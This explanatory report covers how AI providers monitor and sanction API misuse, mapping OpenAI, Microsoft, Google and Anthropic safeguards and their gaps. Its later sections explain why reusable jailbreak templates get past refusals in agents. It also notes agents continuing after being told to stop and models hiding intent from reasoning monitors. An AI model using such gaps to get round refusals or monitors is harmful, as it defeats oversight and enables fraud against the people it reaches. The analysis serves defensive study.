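# Usage policies, monitoring and human review as safeguards for model APIs, and why jailbreak templates get past refusals in agents

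## How developers reach a frontier model, and what a jailbreak template is

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Companies that train these models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, offer them to the public through finished products like the ChatGPT website and through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let another firm's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The company that runs the model and sells access to it is the provider, and the API customer is the developer. Many developers build products for other people, called end users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, also covers developers whose software uses the output directly and developers who are their own end users.

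Providers forbid harmful uses of the API, train their models to refuse harmful requests, scan traffic for violations and employ people to review suspicious cases. Some customers try to get around these safeguards, often with a jailbreak template, a reusable block of text meant to stop the model from refusing. Following an ordinary request from start to finish makes both the safeguards and the template easier to understand.

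### One request, step by step

Suppose a shop that sells furniture online wants an automated agent to answer its phone. The shop, as the developer, opens an account with a provider, accepts the provider's terms and receives an API key, a secret string that its software attaches to every request so the provider can tell who sent it. For some models, the provider asks for more information. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for a firm's legal name, address and tax number, for proof of a person's identity, or for both.

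Next, the shop writes instructions for the model. OpenAI's *Realtime prompting guide* includes a sample persona, a friendly and calm customer-service expert, and OpenAI's *Voice prompting* has an outline with headings for the agent's role, tone, tools, handling of unclear audio and escalation. The caller normally doesn't see these instructions. The shop also supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. OpenAI's *Function calling* includes two examples that a furniture shop needs, a tool that looks up a customer's account and one that refunds a lost order.

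When a customer calls a shop to complain that her table never arrived, the shop's developers can connect her call to a model in several ways. OpenAI's *Voice agents* describes a single model that takes in audio and answers in speech, a live speaking model backed by a separate reasoning model, and a chain that transcribes the speech, runs a text agent and reads the reply aloud. In each case, the model that does the reasoning receives the shop's instructions, the list of tools and the customer's words.

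Before replying to the customer, the model outputs a tool call, a structured output that names the account-lookup tool and fills in her customer number. Nothing has happened outside the provider's computers yet. The shop's software reads the tool call, runs the lookup on the shop's own system, and sends the provider a second request containing the conversation so far and the result. The model then outputs a tool call for the refund. The shop's software issues the refund and sends the result in a third request, and the model produces the sentence that the customer hears.

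A model that runs in a loop like this, calling tools and reading the results before its next step, is an agent. The loop can be simple. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, used little more than a loop that feeds each tool result back to the model. OpenAI lets developers repeat the cycle for as many tool calls as the task requires.

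The provider sees only part of this. Tools that the developer supplies run on the developer's machines, and the provider learns what they did only from what the developer's software sends back. The developer also assembles the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that API customers can send any sequence of messages, including replies labelled as the model's own that the model never produced. Anyone with an API key can exploit this, though honest developers have little reason to.

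### Where each safeguard acts

The first safeguard is the usage policy, a list of prohibited uses that customers accept by contract before they send any requests. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) warns that people who break its rules or circumvent its safeguards may lose access. The policy cannot stop a request from arriving, but it gives the provider grounds to act afterwards and defines what the people building the other safeguards should look for.

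Refusal is a behaviour trained into the model, which declines a request instead of carrying it out. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says that its model Claude learns to decline help with harmful illegal activities and to recognise attempts to produce malicious code or fraudulent content. OpenAI ranks the instructions its models receive, with its own fixed rules first, the developer's instructions second, and the end user's requests below those. A developer can therefore change a great deal about the model's behaviour but in principle cannot switch off the fixed rules. However, OpenAI states in the document that sets out this ranking that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

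An agent can also refuse late. Andriushchenko and colleagues checked every message their agents produced for signs of refusal, because in some runs the agent refused only after several tools had run. In the furniture shop's case, a refusal at the third request would not reverse the refund.

A classifier is an automated system, separate from the model, that labels inputs, outputs or patterns of use as likely violations. Its mark on a piece of content or an account is called a flag. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models that it has prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations, and it can run several at once on the same conversation. One reason to keep classifiers separate is that a provider can update them faster. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a study of how jailbreaks change over the months, points out that retraining a frontier model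 is slow and expensive, so its refusals may lag months behind the newest attacks, whereas a provider can retrain a separate classifier much more often. In their experiments, the researchers retrained theirs weekly.

After a flag, Anthropic can insert extra instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. OpenAI can hold an answer back while it runs further checks. A flag can also send the case to a person. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older, undated Anthropic statement, describes staff who audit the automated systems and decide edge cases. These staff review only a selection of the traffic, since Anthropic says its classifiers must process trillions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

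Account sanctions come last and can be a warning, slower or restricted access, suspension, or termination. The provider can apply a sanction to one end user or to the developer's whole organisation.

That order is the usual one, and Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, lists similar layers in its outside summary of OpenAI's GPT-5: training to refuse or answer safely, real-time classifiers, account-level enforcement, and identifiers for individual users. But suspension can also come before human review. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, software can temporarily suspend a customer's access to the model when traffic passes certain thresholds, and the review takes place during the suspension. When OpenAI suspends a single end user under the same rules, human review and warnings come first.

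### Real-time blocking and after-the-fact review

For an agent, when a check acts matters more than what type of check it is. Real-time blocking means a check can stop an answer or a session while it is still running. Models usually stream their answers, sending text to the user piece by piece as they generate it, so the provider can intervene partway through. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company can delay the stream for a suspicious user while it runs additional checks. If the request fails them, the user receives no text.

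OpenAI adds a check on individual requests from customers with zero data retention, an approved setting that keeps customer content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. These customers can get an error that interrupts an answer already streaming. OpenAI does not explain why they get the extra check, but the likely reason is that it has much less to review later without that content in its logs.

After-the-fact review examines logs once the model has answered. It can catch misuse that no check on a single message could, because each request looks harmless on its own. Anthropic gives automated influence operations as an example. To find such cases, the company summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs that something is wrong with the account as a whole.

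When an organisation repeatedly sends GPT-5 requests that OpenAI's classifier rates as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a limit, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. This delay seems reasonable for a customer who has misunderstood the rules, but it is a long time if the customer is running an agent that finishes a task in minutes.

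Even real-time blocking can come too late for an agent. Suppose a harmful task takes ten tool calls, one per request, and a classifier stops the fourth request before the model answers it. The developer's software has already carried out three actions. With a chatbot, the provider prevents the harm by withholding the harmful text, but an agent may already have done some of the harm in earlier steps that each looked innocent. A block also may not halt a process that is already running. OpenAI warns of this in its technical reference for an alert about agents that may be moving or destroying data without anyone intending it. That is a different problem from customer abuse, but the same caveat applies, since a successfully registered block does not confirm that execution stopped.

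### What makes a jailbreak a template

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its training would otherwise lead it to refuse. Piet and colleagues divide it into two parts, the exploit and the payload. The payload is the harmful request itself. The exploit is the surrounding text whose job is to keep the model from refusing. They write a malicious prompt *x* as

*x* = *e* ‖ *p*

where *e* is the exploit, *p* is the payload, and the bars mean that one follows the other. A jailbreak template is an *e* that stays fixed while *p* changes. Researchers often call it a universal jailbreak. Many of the templates in circulation in 2023 ended in a placeholder, and the person using one replaced the placeholder with a request and altered nothing else.

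Unlike a template, a single-purpose jailbreak disguises one harmful question and works only for that question. Piet and colleagues argue that these jailbreaks are less common because they take more work to make, and they believe that most jailbreaks seen in the wild are universal. This is plausible, but their data cannot establish it. They drew their jailbreaks partly from JailbreakChat, a public website where people uploaded templates and voted on which ones worked. Such a site will mostly contain reusable text, because people have little reason to post a one-off jailbreak.

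Templates suit the API especially well. A chatbot user has to enter the text in each new conversation, whereas a developer's software can send it automatically with every request and change only the task. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that a simple template written for chatbots needed only minor changes to work on agents. However, repetition can also help a classifier detect the abuse, because the same block of text recurs across thousands of requests.

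People often confuse jailbreak templates with prompt injection, in which a third party puts harmful instructions in material the model reads. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101* gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a résumé telling the screening model to let the application through. A web page that an agent opens can carry hidden instructions in the same way. The developer is usually a victim of prompt injection, and the remedy is to keep the agent from obeying text it was only supposed to read. For this reason, OpenAI gives tool results and quoted text no authority over its models by default. A jailbreak template comes from the person whose instructions the model is supposed to follow, and the defense within the model is the short list of rules that no customer may override.

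### When the developer is the abuser

If a caller tries to get something dangerous out of the furniture shop's agent, the shop has reason to help the provider stop it, because the shop could lose its own access if the abuse continues. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers make users log in, limit what they can type, and have a person review outputs before anyone acts on them. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* advises developers to warn, throttle or suspend end users who repeatedly break the rules. Both companies also invite developers to attach a scrambled identifier for each end user to every request. The provider can then trace the abuse to one caller, and OpenAI can block that caller without cutting off the shop's other users.

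Suppose instead that the developer is the abuser, and uses the same software and loop but instructs the agent to pose as a bank and ask the people it phones for their passcodes. The protections in the last paragraph all depended on the developer's good will, so none of them work here. The identifiers are optional, and the developer chooses what they contain. OpenAI also advises developers of agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to check each proposed tool call against an approved scope before running it, but an abusive developer will ignore this advice. The model can't make up for these missing protections by working out who is on the line. OpenAI says that in API applications its model has no way of knowing whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

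It is hard to say how many developers are like this. When OpenAI introduced identity checks in 2025, it wrote that a "small minority" of developers deliberately used its API in violation of its policies, but gave no number, as IT Brew reported in *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025). The check required a government-issued ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder for a banned customer to come straight back. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called it a "baby step". An identity check also does little about stolen keys. A thief who steals the furniture shop's key has the shop's access and good record, and any sanction falls on the shop until it revokes the key.

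The provider therefore has only its own safeguards against an abusive developer: the model's refusal, the classifiers, the reviewers and the power to close the account. Jailbreak templates are written to defeat refusal, the only one of these that can stop a task before the first tool call. If refusal fails, the harm depends on whether the other safeguards stop the agent and how many tool calls it completes before they do.

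## What providers' documents say about monitoring and human review

Once a template has got past the model's refusal, the provider must rely on its rules, monitoring and staff to stop the agent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish documents that describe these safeguards for their own models. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, polices that traffic itself and publishes its own account. Microsoft's account dates from July 2025, Google's from February 2026, and most of OpenAI's documents from November 2026.

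### What customers agree not to do

OpenAI's usage policy, in the version that took effect on 20 November 2026, forbids "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", which covers the agent that poses as a bank. It also forbids weapons development, malicious cyber activity, the sexual exploitation of children and many other uses. Customers may not circumvent OpenAI's safeguards, so a developer who uses a jailbreak template breaks the rules even when the request behind it is harmless. The policy also forbids "unsolicited safety testing", so an outside researcher who tries templates on the API without permission could lose access.

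Another rule that matters for agents bars customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, such as credit, housing, medicine and employment, without human review. OpenAI counts transactions and submissions as actions. The rule covers an agent that turns down loan applications, but probably not the furniture shop's refunds, since a refund on a table rarely affects anyone's safety or access to essential services.

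Anthropic sets similar conditions. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes two of them. A qualified professional must review advice or decisions that directly affect people before the customer issues them, and the customer must tell those people at the start of each session that it is using AI. ConductAtlas's outline of the same policy lists law, medicine, finance, housing, employment and physical actions among the areas that need professional review, and mentions separate guidelines for agents.

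Providers have little means of checking whether developers meet these conditions. The requests a provider receives may look the same whether or not a person approves each tool call, so such rules work mainly on customers who want to follow them.

### Who answers for end users

Developers are mostly responsible for what their users do, since OpenAI can cut off a whole organisation over repeated violations. OpenAI also makes customers who have opted out of ordinary logging responsible for their users' compliance with its policies, and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires. ConductAtlas, a policy tracker, reads Anthropic's policy as obliging companies that build on or resell the API to pass its standards on to their own users, though this is the tracker's interpretation and not a clause it quotes. Anthropic suggests that developers limit end users to a fixed set of prompts,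 or let Claude work only from documents the developer already holds. These limits could work for a furniture shop but not for a company selling a general assistant.

In November 2026, OpenAI began requiring businesses to get approval before giving third parties direct access to its models, because these businesses act as intermediaries. Building a product on top of a model does not require this approval, so the furniture shop is unaffected.

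OpenAI relies on safety identifiers to distinguish an end user who breaks its rules from a developer who has done nothing wrong. Developers can choose to attach these identifiers to their requests. OpenAI advises making them by hashing each user's username or email address, a one-way scrambling that lets the company recognise the same person again without learning who they are. For people who have not logged in, the developer can send a session ID instead. This is weaker because a session ID normally changes with each session, so a blocked user could get a new one by starting another.

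When OpenAI is highly confident that an end user has violated its policy, it blocks that person's identifier from its models. If a developer doesn't send identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation under its cybersecurity checks. Identifiers do not carry over between APIs or sessions, so a shop that sends one with its text requests must send it again whenever it opens a voice session. OpenAI also depends on the shop to stop a blocked person from opening a new account. For now, OpenAI's blocks on individual identifiers apply to risky biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a caller who uses the shop's agent for ordinary fraud might not trigger one.

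### From scan to flag

Microsoft and Google's *Abuse monitoring* each describe the whole process, from scanning to sanctions, on a single page. OpenAI describes it across several documents, the most general of which is *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Anthropic covers retention separately from enforcement.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft (Azure) | Google (Gemini API) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
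| How long content is kept | Abuse logs up to 30 days by default | No period on its abuse-monitoring page, which refers to a separate data page | Prompts, context and outputs for 55 days | Flagged inputs and outputs up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years |
| What automated systems do | Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and matching against known files | Rate single items for severity, then score patterns of use | Scan for prohibited content | Classifiers on conversations, plus analysis of account activity |
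| When staff may read content | When content has a flag, unless a data setting prevents it | When automated review is unsure or unavailable | When content has a flag, or a project is repeatedly suspicious | For edge cases and audits of the automated systems |
| Sanctions | Warning, delayed answers, block on one end user, loss of access for the organisation | Email, suspension, termination | Email, usage limits, suspension, account closure | Warning, throttling, suspension, termination, blocked or altered outputs |
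| Ways to contest | Email or support request | Chance to explain or fix the problem, except in severe or recurring cases | Appeal link with a suspension or closure | Appeals against bans |

Microsoft gives the fullest account of how individual flags combine into evidence of misuse. Its classifiers scan prompts and outputs for harmful text and images and assign a severity level. A second system then scores the customer's pattern of use, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, how it is trending and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Microsoft says recurring jailbreak attempts are a sign of intent and likely to raise the score. A developer who reuses a jailbreak template fits this description, provided the classifiers recognise the template.

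Agents are harder to score than chatbots in this scheme. Microsoft describes classifiers for harmful text and images, but a tool call that opens a web page or fills in a form may contain neither. If the classifiers find little harmful content in each request, the second system has little to add up.

Retention periods limit how far back a reviewer can look. If a developer runs a fraud slowly over three months, OpenAI's and Google's earliest logs of it will by default be gone before it ends, unless a flag or an investigation leads the company to keep them longer. Anthropic's periods are much longer, but they apply only after a classifier has flagged something. From a seven-year-old classifier score, a reviewer can see that the account was flagged before, but not what the customer wrote. Anthropic also reserves the right to keep material for as long as it needs to combat policy violations.

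### When staff may read content

Microsoft usually has an AI model review flagged content before a person does. It may sample flagged prompts and outputs and have the model check whether the original flag was right. Its abuse-monitoring system does not store the content that the model reviews. Employees review content when the automated review of a complex case falls short of a confidence threshold, or when no automated reviewer is available. They use secured workstations, and a team manager must approve each request for access. For services that customers deploy in the European Economic Area, the human reviewers are located there too.

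Google's authorised employees look at flagged content on an internal review platform and "either confirm or correct the classification" according to written guidelines. Microsoft describes its human review in almost the same sentence. Google does not mention an AI reviewer at this stage. OpenAI says in its general statement only that its team may review flagged content to decide on a response.

Microsoft's arrangement should let reviewers get through more cases, because they handle only the doubtful ones. But if two automated systems in a row make a confident mistake, the case may never reach a person. Microsoft does not estimate how often this happens. It exempts some customers who handle highly sensitive data from human review, and acknowledges that detection may be less accurate for them.

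### Sanctions and appeals

All four companies can respond in steps. Google first emails the customer to understand the use and, if possible, bring it into compliance. It can then limit access, suspend it, and finally close the customer's access to the Gemini API and other Google services. This last step could be serious, since a developer may depend on Google for much more than a model. Microsoft usually gives customers a chance to explain or fix the problem and take steps to prevent a recurrence. OpenAI considers the severity of the violation, the customer's past record and legal requirements.

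Anthropic's policy lets it throttle, suspend or terminate access, and "block or modify model outputs" when an input breaks the rules, according to the clause that the tracker ConductAtlas quotes. Anthropic publishes counts of appeals and of the bans it has overturned, so a route of appeal exists, but ConductAtlas objects that the clause offers neither an appeal nor time to fix a violation.

A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can write to the company, which promises to reverse the sanction if the appeal succeeds. If the system keeps blocking individual requests, OpenAI asks for the exact safety message, the model, the time, the request ID and a redacted description of the task. Cybersecurity suspensions last seven days, and a customer who needs access sooner can contact support. Despite its promise to reverse mistaken sanctions, OpenAI also says it currently cannot unblock an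 individual safety identifier, so it is unclear what a successful appeal would restore for an end user whom a classifier has misjudged.

### OpenAI's data settings, one by one

OpenAI stores two kinds of data from API traffic. It uses abuse monitoring logs to enforce its policies, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Application state is the data a feature needs to work, such as a conversation that an agent will resume later. Most of OpenAI's privacy settings concern the logs, and each setting changes what automated systems and human reviewers can still see.

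By default, OpenAI keeps logs of all API feature use for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where OpenAI reasonably needs the data to protect its services or other people. During that time, automated systems can compare many requests from the same customer, and staff can read what those systems flag. Customers who want less logging must apply, and OpenAI approves them individually, which makes it less likely that someone who has just opened an account to run a scam will have reduced logging.

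Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps customer content out of the logs. Automated checks can still examine a request as it is processed, but staff have no logged prompt or response to review afterwards. The setting doesn't change application state, so conversations the developer has chosen to store remain stored.

Zero Data Retention also excludes content from the logs, and it overrides any instruction from the developer's software to store responses. OpenAI's staff cannot review the content, and its automated systems assess each interaction separately. Some features are ineligible, such as the Agents API, which may keep application state until the customer deletes it. The Realtime API, which a developer might use for a voice agent, is eligible.

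Some misuse is visible only across several interactions, so judging each one separately misses it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives examples. Bad actors may probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise an attack as routine research, and an agent may continue after its user has told it to stop.

Private Safety Processing lets OpenAI monitor customers on Zero Data Retention while their content stays on storage they control. OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find one, OpenAI's staff learn the alert's category and severity but not the content. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the underlying material, for example to support an appeal. OpenAI previewed the system in August 2026 and listed it among its data settings by November.

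This seems a sensible compromise for a bank or a hospital. It works less well when the customer is the abuser, because only the customer can read the evidence, and they have a reason to hide it. OpenAI would have to cut off the account based only on a category and a severity rating.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic, by contrast, initially required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic has since moved to soften that rule. PhyseaWiki, a third-party reference site, quotes Anthropic as saying that it may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years even under zero data retention. If this second-hand quotation is accurate, "zero data retention" means different things at OpenAI and Anthropic.

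OpenAI also reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw the stricter settings, Zero Data Retention and Modified Abuse Monitoring, from particular customers for particular models. In one form of this, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing (formerly called Eyes Off), OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. Automated systems can review flagged content and a sample of other requests, but staff cannot read any of it unless the law requires them to.

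Safety Retention goes further, and OpenAI uses it only when it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a potential violation, and staff may read it. Unflagged content is handled as before. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in advance, which is fair to honest businesses but also gives dishonest customers a warning. Neither form of retention is available for the Realtime API.

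Even under Zero Data Retention, Modified Abuse Monitoring and Private Retention, OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps an image for staff to review if a classifier detects a possible match. US law requires the company to report apparent material of this kind. This exception does not cover text or speech, so reviewers cannot use it to check what a voice agent says on the phone.

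### Monitoring what an agent does

Most of the checks above look for customers who misuse a model. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a separate system that looks for agents that misread their instructions. It reviews the model's reasoning and actions in high-stakes situations, such as moving sensitive data or making destructive changes, and can stop the conversation if it finds a problem. The review is asynchronous, so the agent keeps working and may delete files before the monitor detects a problem.

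How much protection developers get depends on how they build their software. OpenAI's Responses API, its main interface for agents, can carry context from one request to the next in several ways, including stored reasoning and a continuous connection. When software uses these, the monitor can recognise that a request continues an earlier conversation and block it. Otherwise, the monitor can still raise an alert but does not block anything automatically. The monitor does not cover the older Chat Completions API, though OpenAI says its other safety checks still apply there.

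When the monitor blocks a conversation, the developer's software receives an error, sometimes after part of the answer has already arrived. OpenAI tells developers to preserve their records, to have a person compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do, and not to retry automatically. There is no general way to resume the conversation. Developers can sign up for alerts, but an alert may not include a reason, particularly under Zero Data Retention, and OpenAI warns that a flag does not prove that anyone broke a rule.

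This system offers little protection against a jailbreak template. It checks whether the agent is following its user's instructions properly, and an agent that carries out a fraud for a developer is doing so. It might still catch a harmful task by accident if the task involves sensitive data or destructive actions, but OpenAI does not present it as a check on customers.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to its own employees and external deployment to customers, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research it relies heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a model can reach. As access widens, OpenAI says, the model's alignment and system-level controls matter more. Alignment here means roughly that the model reliably behaves as its makers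 intend, which includes refusing harmful requests. OpenAI therefore puts more weight on trained behaviour for customers' agents than it does during research, and jailbreak templates attack that behaviour.

OpenAI also says that it now monitors its frontier models in most deployments inside and outside the company, and in every internal deployment where the model has tools. It does not claim full coverage outside the company, which fits the patchy coverage of misalignment monitoring. The post adds that monitors depend on what a model reveals. A model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves this out.

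### From approving uses to vetting customers

In 2021, before monitoring became its main defence, OpenAI reviewed what developers wanted to build. According to the change log of its usage policy, the company clarified in February 2021 that tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts were not allowed, and in March it added detailed requirements for individual cases. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting an application. On 9 November it stopped requiring them to register applications at all, and said that it would look for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods".

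Reviewing an application in advance can stop a harmful product before its first request, but only if the developer describes it honestly, and staff have to read every submission. Monitoring shows what customers do, but only after they have started. The identity checks OpenAI introduced in 2025 filled part of the gap, but they do not reveal what a customer intends to do.

OpenAI has gone back to approving customers one at a time for its most dangerous capabilities. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme reviews people and organisations who want fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, and approval covers only the named person or service, project, model and product. The programme's Daybreak Blue level does not give access to the specialist models, which require separate approval under Daybreak Red. To use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates at the highest risk level for cybersecurity, customers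 must also list the internet addresses their requests will come from. A similar programme covers the life sciences. The November 2026 usage policy also requires prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses.

Requiring approval for a specialist model helps protect against jailbreak templates, because a template can only draw out abilities the model already has and can't give a developer access to a different model. But vetting doesn't control how developers use the model once they are approved. OpenAI notes that approved access "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope", and leaves those to the customer.

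Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts how, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, after reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" and suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide after nineteen days, while Mythos 5 was to be available only to approved US organisations.

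Critics of vetted access object mainly to how providers and governments choose whom to admit. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the standards as fragmented and set ad hoc by AI companies for different groups. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that nobody has published the criteria for selecting the approved organisations. This is a fair complaint about legitimacy, and it also matters for safety, because without the criteria outsiders can't tell whether a careful abuser would pass.

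### What the documents can establish

These documents are good evidence of what providers permit themselves to do, but much weaker evidence of what they do, because much of the wording is optional. Microsoft says flagged prompts "might be sampled", OpenAI says its team "may review" content, and Google says it "may limit" access. A provider could review one flagged request in ten thousand without contradicting any of these statements.

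In their descriptions of monitoring, none of the four companies says what share of traffic is flagged, what share of flags a person reads, or how long an account usually stays active after its first flag. OpenAI expects its cybersecurity checks to affect "only a small portion of traffic" and says it is still calibrating them, but those statements don't show how many attacks the checks miss. Anthropic's counts of banned accounts are a different kind of evidence because they record action taken.

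The documents are more conclusive about gaps. If OpenAI's settings keep its staff from seeing a customer's prompts, no reviewer will find fraud by reading them, however good the procedures are elsewhere. Misalignment monitoring will also never stop an agent built on Chat Completions. Developers can learn about both gaps from public pages before sending any requests.

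## Why a reusable template gets past refusals, especially in agents

Researchers have several explanations for why a fixed block of text gets past refusals. These explanations predict different conditions under which a template should work, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the reasons why safeguards fail "insufficiently understood". Later experiments on agents have partly explained these failures.

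### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation, which starts from how companies build chat models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. It then learns to follow instructions, and safety training teaches it to refuse certain requests. The same model has to satisfy all of this training at once.

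The term "competing objectives" describes what happens when a model's training goals conflict. Instruction training penalises a model for refusing harmless requests, and pretraining makes it continue a text as similar texts usually continue. A template can surround a harmful request with instructions that look harmless but leave little room for a refusal. The model follows them, and once it has begun to comply, a sudden refusal is an unlikely continuation.

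Mismatched generalisation means that safety training doesn't extend to everything the model can do. A model may have learned to read an unusual encoding in pretraining, while its refusal examples were all in ordinary prose. It can then carry out an encoded request that it would refuse in plain words. Wei and colleagues also listed unusual output formats, such as JSON, a standard format for structured data, among the likely gaps. Agents usually write their tool calls in JSON, so this anticipated a weakness of agents, although the experiments were on chatbots.

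If competing objectives explain why a jailbreak works, it should stop working when someone keeps its form but removes the conflict. When Wei and colleagues replaced the key part of one attack with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. When they reversed the instructions in another, it gave no prohibited answer to any request in their set. This is good evidence that the conflict mattered for GPT-4 in 2023. The case for mismatched generalisation is weaker, because outsiders cannot see a company's safety training examples, and the researchers had to infer that encoded requests were missing from them.

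Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the requests tested, including all 32 taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. This shows that the ideas are useful for finding jailbreaks, but not that they account for all jailbreaks. The attackers also had less control than a developer has, since they could use only the chat interface and could not change the system's instructions or the earlier messages.

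Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not remove the conflict between objectives, and that a safeguard has to be as capable as the model it guards. Both conclusions still matter for monitoring. A small classifier that cannot read an encoding will let through a request that the model understands.

### Refusal in the first few words

A second line of work looks at where in the answer safety training has its effect. A model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with their untrained versions at each position *k* of a harmful answer, using

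*D*<sub>KL</sub>( π<sub>trained</sub>(· | *x*, *y*<sub>&lt;*k*</sub>) ‖ π<sub>untrained</sub>(· | *x*, *y*<sub>&lt;*k*</sub>) )

Here *x* is the harmful request, *y*<sub>&lt;*k*</sub> is the part of the answer before position *k*, and π gives a model's probabilities for the next token. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as a model without safety training would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

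The researchers also tested how an answer's opening words affect the rest of it. Meta's Llama-2-7B, before any safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When they forced its answers to begin with a typical refusal phrase, the rate fell to as little as 2.1%, depending on the phrase. When they instead started the safety-trained models' answers with harmful text, the rate rose from almost zero to more than half as that text got longer.

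Training could easily produce this. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse. When a model learns from ratings of its own answers and always opens with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful answer, so it gets almost no practice at stopping partway. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal, and it resisted several common attacks better.

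If alignment is shallow, anything that gets a model past its usual opening words should work on almost any request, which fits how reusable templates behave. The measurements come from two small models that are now old, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow alignment as an established feature of current models. Its remedy is to have the model write out an assessment of the request before it decides whether to answer. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), researchers disabled the neurons that a model relied on for reasoning. The model's reasoning became much worse while its safety behaviour hardly changed, so its refusals probably depended more on recognising patterns than on thinking the request through.

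The model may commit to refusing or complying even before it writes its first word. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of this working to predict whether the model would finally refuse. The AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliance, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first word alone predicted almost nothing. The signal in the internal state rose sharply as the model reached the end of the prompt, which suggests that a template has largely succeeded or failed by the time the model has finished reading it.

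### Why one text works on many requests and several models

Some jailbreaks seem to persuade the model that a request is harmless, but others don't. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found one internal signal for how harmful a request is and another for refusing. Jailbreaks based on persuasion could lower the harmfulness signal. Other methods suppressed the refusal signal, and in some of those cases the model still registered the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) found the two signals nearly independent in some layers of the models it examined, and hypothesizes that certain jailbreaks work by exploiting this separation.

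If a template acts on the refusal signal, the request that follows it matters much less. In the notation of Piet and colleagues, the exploit *e* works the same way whatever the payload *p* is. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) gives this some experimental support. It measured the typical shift that each kind of jailbreak caused in a model's internal state. The shifts pointed in broadly similar directions, with a cosine similarity mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. Subtracting the shift for one kind of jailbreak also stopped many jailbreaks of other kinds. In two of the four models, subtracting a single shift stopped every previously successful jailbreak in the test.

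The jailbreaks in that study included examples of both competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, so the two explanations may describe different ways of exploiting the same internal weakness, at least in the open models of 2024.

A template that works on one company's model sometimes works on another's. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that this is more likely when the jailbreak works strongly on the first model and the two models represent text similarly internally. They suggest that the underlying flaw lies in the representations themselves, and that gaps in safety training explain only part of the problem. This partly conflicts with the mismatched generalisation explanation, which implies that broader safety training should close most of the gaps.

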